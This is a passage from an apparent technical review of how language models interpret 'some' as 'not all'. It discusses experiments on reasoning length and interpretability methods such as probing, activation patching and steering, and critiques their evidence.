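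High accuracy on these items is therefore no evidence that a model uses the partitive or subject position. Even an association between a model's answers and the partitive could arise because people tend to use "some of" for groups that are in fact divided. A researcher can look for the utterance's own contribution by comparing the two conditions:

change = log-odds of "true" with the utterance − log-odds of "true" without it

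The log-odds are the logarithm of P(true) / P(false). A model that relied only on prior belief would show a change in log-odds near zero for every sentence, even if its accuracy were high.

Subtracting the baseline would not fully isolate the partitive, though, because the interpretation repeats the utterance's wording. One item asks about "some, but not all, of my favorite people in music", so the control prompt still contains the partitive. A clean test would use the same interpretation for both versions of the utterance. For example, the model would judge "Chris did not eat all of the cookies" after "Chris ate some of the cookies" and again after "Chris ate some cookies". Any prior belief about Chris and the cookies would then be equal in the two prompts.

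Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence fell when the speaker took the inference back, for example by adding "I think they all do that now". For Qwen 2.5 72B, the probability of "true" fell in 76% of the items. When the added sentence supported "not all" instead, the probability rose in only 2%. Rises may have been rare because the probability was already too high to increase, or because almost any extra sentence lowered it. If almost any sentence lowered it, the 76% figure is weaker evidence that the model was sensitive to what the speaker said. Comparing the size of the fall after the two kinds of sentence would help to decide between these explanations.

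People scored 100% on the original items, even though nearly half of Degen's ratings were below the midpoint. This is because the researchers standardized each person's ratings and counted an item as correct if its average was then above zero. Half of the items that each person rated included a cancelling sentence, which lowered that person's average and made the other items look high by comparison. The 100% therefore does not mean that people find the inference equally strong in all 46 sentences. A researcher could test for graded sensitivity directly by correlating Degen's ratings for these sentences with the change in log-odds.

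### The effect of longer reasoning

With the utterance present, GPT-5.2 accepted the "not all" interpretation in 80% of the items when it answered immediately and in 67% when it reasoned first. Kou and colleagues studied this effect systematically. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and users can often limit its length or switch it off. Changing this setting does not alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

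Most of their test sentences for "some" and "or" came from IMPPRES. In the main version of the task, models answer the yes/no question mentioned earlier, which is whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" thinks that some of them don't. "Yes" counts as the pragmatic answer and "no" as the literal one. The table shows how much the percentage of pragmatic answers changed with more reasoning, in percentage points. The change is from the lowest to the highest effort setting for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, and from reasoning off to reasoning on for the other models.

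| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 |

Longer reasoning made 30 of 40 models with publicly available weights significantly more literal for "some", "or" or both. Four became less literal, one became more literal only in the yes/no format, and five showed no significant change. Longer reasoning also improved models' interpretation of indirect answers in many cases, and the larger Qwen3 models drew slightly more inferences from word pairs like "good" and "excellent", so it did not make models more literal in general.

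The question format explains some of the exceptions. When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, reasoning reduced the pragmatic answers of Magistral-Small, one of the four, by 52.9 points. Its apparent gain under the original wording came mostly from saying "yes" more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became more literal when it had three options instead of yes and no.

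The question format also affects the main result. With the reworded question, reasoning made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic by 22.7 points, starting from almost zero. The three-option version still showed a 34-point drop in pragmatic answers for "some", which a preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain because neither is an option. But that version asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, and the literal answer to that logical question is correct. The drop is well supported across many models, but its size for any one model depends on the wording.

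To find out when a model's answer changes during reasoning, Kou and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning and then cut the text after 0, 32 or more tokens, up to 2,048. After each cut, they closed the reasoning section and made the model answer from what remained. For "some", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning text, in 52.0% after 128 tokens and in 1.1% after the complete text. For 67.4% of the reasoning texts, the model gave the pragmatic answer after at least one early cut but the literal answer after the complete text.

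Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel". Qwen3-32B did not show the early rise; its rate of pragmatic answers only fell. The 67.4% may be somewhat inflated, because it counts a pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts, and a model whose answers vary between cuts has several chances to give one. The method changes the text that the model answers from, so it shows how the answer depends on that text but not, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, what the model represented internally at that point.

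Even with the same weights, a linguistic feature can change the percentage of pragmatic answers by very different amounts, depending on the starting percentage. Suppose that adding the partitive "of the" always raises the log-odds of the pragmatic answer by 1. This would raise the percentage from 52% to about 75%, but from 1.1% to only about 3%. A researcher who tested Qwen3-8B only after complete reasoning could easily conclude that the partitive had no effect, although in this example it changes the log-odds equally at both starting points.

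A test should therefore use several reasoning lengths and compare log-odds as well as final answers. It should also specify the exact model version. The OLMo-3 base model chose the pragmatic reading of "some" in 75.6% of cases. After training on examples of written reasoning, it did so in only 39.7%, even when it had to answer without reasoning. In Tülu-3, the drop came later, during training on preferences between answers. What a model learned about "some" from ordinary text may be easier to observe before these stages.

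### Tests of individual features

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test whether the partitive, subject position or previous mention changes the strength of this inference in current large language models. The closest experiments vary the context or use different words.

Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, placed 198 sentences after a question with "all" or "any", such as "Should all information be secret?" followed by "Some information should be secret." The question with "all" makes the stronger statement relevant, which should strengthen the inference. BERT showed no significant difference between the two contexts. GPT-2's median surprisal was slightly higher after "all" (6.33 against 6.09), but Cho and Kim measured it on the token after the answer, which is at best an indirect measure of how the model interpreted "some". All 198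 sentences have "some" in the subject, so the study cannot test the effect of subject position.

Kou and colleagues varied what the speaker knew by having the speaker check either all of the objects or only some of them. This made little difference to most models' answers. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers was only 4.2 percentage points higher when the speaker had full knowledge. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort. So at least one recent model responds strongly to whether the speaker has full knowledge, a condition that Grice's account of the inference requires.

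In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) compared "even" and "only". If even Mike can bake a cake, he is probably not much of a baker; if only Mike can, he is probably a good one. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the ability of the person in each of 60 sentences from 1 to 5. People gave averages of 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", and the model gave 1.41 and 5.00. The model's ratings differed in the same direction as people's, but the difference was about 60% larger, and the model gave every "only" sentence a 5. The two words also appeared in different sets of sentences rather than in minimal pairs.

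Current models would allow a fuller test of the "some" features than the original encoder did, because they accept a whole conversation as input, so a researcher could also vary previous mention. The 800 sentences from the minimal-pair experiment already cover the partitive, subject position and modification. People would need to rate the same sentences. Ideally, they would also rate some new ones, because Degen's article and examples have been public for years and a current model may have been trained on them.

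## Interventions on internal states: testing what a model uses

Schuster and colleagues worded their main finding in more than one way. In an earlier draft, they wrote that the associations between linguistic features and inference strength are "inferable from statistical input". The published paper's abstract suggests that the model "learns to use linguistic features", but its conclusion says only that the model "learned associations".

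The draft's sentence is about the data, and it is true if the sentences and their ratings contain enough information for a network to pick up the associations. The held-out predictions and the regression are reasonable evidence that they do. The sentence in the abstract is a claim about use inside the network, as defined earlier, so testing it requires changing an internal state.

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims about association. Interventions, in which a researcher changes something and measures the result, support claims about the effect of that change under the tested conditions. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened to one particular input, need still stronger evidence. Their running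 example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the numbers in one layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not help produce it.

Minimal pairs already count as interventions on this ladder because the researcher changes the wording, but they don't show how the model gets from the words to its prediction.

### Finding a feature in the hidden states

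A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts a feature from a network's hidden states. To look for the partitive, a researcher would run Degen's sentences through the encoder, save the hidden state h at "some" each time, and use part of the data to fit

P(partitive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the numbers in w and b. If the probe is usually right about the remaining sentences, the hidden state contains information about the partitive.

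A probe for the partitive would almost certainly succeed, because BERT's vector for "some" depends on the next word. Even an encoder trained for an unrelated task would probably pass. Probes are more useful for features that no single word marks. A probe could check Schuster and colleagues' suggestion that the states of words in a subject encode that it is a subject. It could also test their explanation of the determiner strength result, by predicting people's strength ratings from BERT's vector for "some" before any training on the inference ratings.

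A probe's high score may reflect the probe more than the encoder. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers and there are only 1,362 sentences, so a probe could easily memorize the sentences' labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same probe to predict those labels, and subtracts its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real feature. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. If a probe scored 97% on subject position and 92% on the control task, the 97% would be weak evidence about the encoder.

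The control task needs adapting here because every probed word is "some" and would get the same label. One solution is to assign the random labels to the nouns instead, such as 1 for "farmers" and 0 for "pirates", and train the probe to predict the noun's label from the hidden state at "some".

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the sentence vector contains the information. The encoder's final layer responds to a single direction in that vector. If the partitive information lies at right angles to that direction, it does not affect the layer's output, even if a probe can easily decode it.

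### Removing a feature and measuring again

An obvious next step is to erase the information and see whether the predictions change. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. If w is the direction the probe relies on, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each hidden state with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

This sets the component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Another probe may still find the feature in a different direction, so the researcher repeats the step until new probes do no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues reported that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the feature mattered.

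An experiment on the encoder would measure the partitive effect on the 800 handwritten sentences. Suppose that removing the directions found by a probe for partitives reduced the effect from 0.8 points to 0.1, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.8. The encoder would then depend on something in the erased directions, but that might not be the partitive itself. Partitives usually refer to known groups, so a probe trained on them would probably pick up that information too, and removing its directions would erase both.

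### Copying a state from one sentence to another

Activation patching replaces a state with one that the network computed for a different sentence, rather than erasing anything. We can reuse the earlier invented predictions of 4.9 for "Some of the farmers milked the goats" and 4.1 for "Some farmers milked the goats".

1. Run the partitive sentence and save the hidden state at "some".
2. Run the plain sentence up to the point where the network has computed its own state at "some".
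3. Overwrite that state with the saved one and let the network finish.
4. Compare the new prediction with 4.1 and 4.9.

The result is easiest to read as a share of the original difference:

share recovered = (patched − plain) / (partitive − plain)

Repeating the procedure for other words might give these invented results:

| State copied from the partitive sentence | Predicted rating | Share recovered |
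|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 0% |
| "Some" | 4.7 | 75% |
| "farmers" | 4.3 | 25% |
| "goats" | 4.1 | 0% |

Here, most of the partitive's influence on the rating passes through the state at "some". The shares need not add up to 100%, because changing the state at one word also changes the attention weights of the others. The researcher should also patch in the opposite direction, copying the plain sentence's state at "some" into the partitive sentence. If the prediction stayed near 4.9, the states at the other words would be enough to keep the rating high without the partitive's state at "some".

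The result depends on which of the encoder's states the researcher copies. The prediction depends only on the sentence vector, so copying that vector always recovers 100% and is uninformative. Copying BERT's vector for "some" lets the LSTM pass the difference on to neighbouring words, whereas copying the LSTM's top state for "some" can affect only the attention weights and the average.

**Sentences of different length.** The partitive sentence has two extra words, so the researcher has to match states by word, not position. For "farmers", this means copying the state from the fourth word of one sentence to the second word of the other. "Of" and "the" have no counterpart in the plain sentence, so the researcher can't use this pair to test their states. A pair of equal length avoids the problem. "Some of the valley farmers milked the goats" and "Some farmers of the valley milked the goats"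 contain the same eight words, but only the first has a partitive. A difference between their predictions couldn't come from length or the presence of "of", and a researcher could copy all the states from the second word to the fifth.

In language models that read from left to right, the state has to be copied at a different word, because the state at "some" contains nothing about a later "of" and copying it would have no effect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching with sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", after which the model has to complete a passive version with the right noun. The state that changes the answer is at the subject in early layers and at the final word in later layers, so an experiment that tried only one layer or one word could easily miss the effect.

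**Copying part of a state.** The state at "some" contains information about much besides the partitive, and copying all of it transfers everything at once. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give the formula for a more selective copy, which in this case is

h_new = P·h_partitive + (I − P)·h_plain

The matrix P keeps the part of a state that lies in chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The new state therefore has the partitive sentence's values in those directions and the plain sentence's values everywhere else. An algorithm finds the directions by adjusting them until copying the values in them changes the output as expected. Researchers usually have to work out the expected output for each pair beforehand, but Muratore and Mathis take it from the model's own answers. That would suit the encoder, because its prediction for the partitive sentence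 is the natural target.

### Experiments on other pragmatic inferences

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, applied probing and patching to a pragmatic task other than scalar inference. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answered "walk", even though the car has to be there. The experiment used 100 scenarios with an unstated constraint of this kind. Each also had a version without the constraint and a version that stated it.

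The researchers trained probes to distinguish the original scenarios from those without the constraint. They then copied the state at the final word of the explicit version into each of the other two versions and measured how much the gap between the log probabilities of the correct and tempting answers changed.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Change in gap, original scenarios | Change in gap, constraint removed |
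|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | +6.38 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.0% | −0.07 | +0.03 |

A change of 6.38 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by about 590, while a change of −0.07 leaves them almost unchanged. Both probes are accurate, but only one patch has a substantial effect, so probe accuracy would have predicted the result poorly. Copying the complete final state could have carried over an answer the model had already computed, without affecting its reasoning about the constraint. The small change in the scenarios without the constraint counts against this, because a copied answer should have shifted those too.

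Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint but that this information does not reach its decision. Their evidence does not fully establish either claim. The probe could have succeeded by detecting phrasing that the edited scenarios shared rather than the constraint itself. The patch failed, but it covered only one layer and one position, and they acknowledge that copying states from several layers might work.

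Research on presupposition, the information that a sentence takes for granted, has relied more on measures that don't change internal states. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife." People conclude that Theo has a wife, whereas formal theories predict only that he has one if he hates sonnets. The researchers built about 8,500 sentence pairs and tested four models, using attention weights and gradients. They report that the models broadly agree with people but rely on shallow pattern matching. That is a claim about what the models use, but neither measure changes an internal state, so the evidence bears on which words matter and not on what the models compute from them.

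Another way to look for features is with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number corresponds to something a person can recognize. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study that used them to find features at six levels of language, including syntax and pragmatics. The researchers checked the features against minimal pairs, then altered them and measured the effect on the model's output. The same design would work for the partitive if one of the numbers were high after "some of" and low otherwise.

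### Pushing "some" towards "not all"

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state to move the model towards a chosen interpretation. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, applied this to scalar inferences. The dataset has 121 pairs of weak and strong words, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot". For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 100 sets of three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and with "not all". Cho gives the total as 121,000 sentence instances, but 121 × 100 is 12,100 sets, or 36,300 sentences. The error should not affect the main correlations, because they compare the 121 word pairs.

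Cho extracted a vector for every sentence from several layers of four open models. The steering direction v is the difference between the vectors of the "not all" and the "all" sentences, estimated from three sets per word pair and then held constant. The vector h of the "some" sentence becomes

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the push. A sentence counts as having the pragmatic interpretation if h′ is closer to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

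Without steering, few sentences counted as pragmatic. Cho then steered the model in two ways, using either the same strength for every word pair or five strengths set by grades from A to E, which are meant to reflect how readily people draw the inference from each pair. Both methods made pragmatic interpretations much more common. The table gives the correlation between the word pairs' preferences before and after steering.

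| Model | Same strength for all | Strength set by grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Cho concludes that the models' internal representations encode graded sensitivity to the inference. The design makes that hard to establish, starting with the fact that the overall shift is close to a geometric certainty. Write p for the vector of the "not all" sentence and l for that of the "all" sentence. If they are equally long, a sentence counts as pragmatic when

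h·(p − l) + α v·(p − l) > 0

Since v is an average of differences like p − l, the second term will nearly always be positive, and a large enough α will turn almost any sentence pragmatic. The same would happen with vectors unrelated to inferences.

For the graded result, Cho chose larger values of α for the higher grades, so the design itself produces larger shifts in those grades. The higher correlations may only reflect weaker interventions. A strong intervention moves nearly every word pair to the top and erases their original order, while a weaker one preserves some of it. Shuffling the grades among the word pairs while keeping the same five strengths would show whether the grades themselves matter.

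The direction may also reflect negation more than scalar inference. Only the "not all" sentences contain a negation, which could explain why the "some" sentences start out closer to the "all" sentences and why adding v brings them closer to "not all".

Perhaps the most important limitation is that Cho shifted the vectors after extracting them. The models never continued from the shifted states, so Cho could not measure any change in their answers. The study is about how sentence vectors are arranged, and it supports claims about association on the ladder of Joshi and colleagues. Cho acknowledges that similarity between vectors may not match how people would interpret the models' output.

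Adding v inside the running model and measuring its answers would make the study a true intervention, but success would not show that the model normally uses v to arrive at "not all". For example, the inference encoder's final layer computes w·m + b from the sentence vector m, so adding any positive multiple of w to m raises the predicted rating of any sentence. This would be true even if the encoder had learned nothing about partitives. Similarly, Muratore and Mathis got a language model to produce answers of their choice in 94.8% of held-out requests, but this does not show how the model produces its answers when nobody intervenes.

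### How a successful intervention can mislead

Copying part of a state can go wrong in a similar way, even when both sentences are natural. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for partitives and −1 for other sentences, and nothing later in the network uses it. The predicted rating is 4 plus the second number, which is 0 for both farmers sentences. The network therefore predicts 4 for both and makes no use of the partitive.

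Now a researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the partitive state (1, 0) into the plain state (−1, 0). The formula for copying part of a state gives (0, 1), and the prediction rises from 4 to 5. The diagonal combines the first number, which distinguishes the sentences, with the second, which controls the output, so the intervention creates a link between them that the network does not have.

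Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that suitable directions exist under fairly mild conditions, and that an algorithm searching for directions with the expected effect can find them. In one experiment they used a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They still found directions in Pythia-1B, a small language model, where intervening made the model behave as if it followed the rule.

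In the example with two numbers, the mistake is visible in the original predictions, which are equal, so there is no partitive effect to explain. The mistake is harder to notice when the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might well do so by tracking whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues found a direction that, when copied from one sum to another, changed the answer by ten, as a carry would. But removing the two-dimensional space that contained this direction lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random spaces of the same size. A model that depended on this space for carrying should have lost far more. They add that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removal, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model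 doesn't depend on this space to carry.

Both checks would apply to the inference encoder. After finding directions that seem to transmit the partitive, a researcher could remove them and see whether the partitive effect disappears. The researcher could also run the same search for a feature that cannot affect the inference, such as whether the noun has an even number of letters. If that search succeeded equally well, success with the partitive would be very weak evidence that the encoder uses it.

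**States that never occur naturally.** In the example with two numbers, the patched state begins with 0, but the state of every real sentence begins with 1 or −1. A network's response to a state it never computes by itself may be poor evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Steering with a large α carries the same risk. Copying complete states is safer because the network produced each of them, but the combination can still be new. For example, after the patch at "some", the farmers sentence has a state for "some" that indicates "of" comes next and a state for "farmers" that indicates it does not.

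If copying the state at "some" raises the prediction, that state might represent the partitive construction, the fact that the next word is "of", or a group that the listener already knows. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and only a different kind of test can separate them. The control pairs suggested earlier for the minimal-pair experiment would also work here. Directions that represent the partitive should distinguish "some of my goats" from "some goats", but not "some goats of the village" from "some goats in the village".

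*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern inside the network, from its content, which is what the pattern stands for. Patching can locate a vehicle and show that it affects the output. Working out its content requires testing a wide range of sentences, and that content may not match a linguist's category. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. One description based on partitives and another based on known groups might both predict the effects of interventions well. The choice between them would then depend on what the researcher wants to explain.
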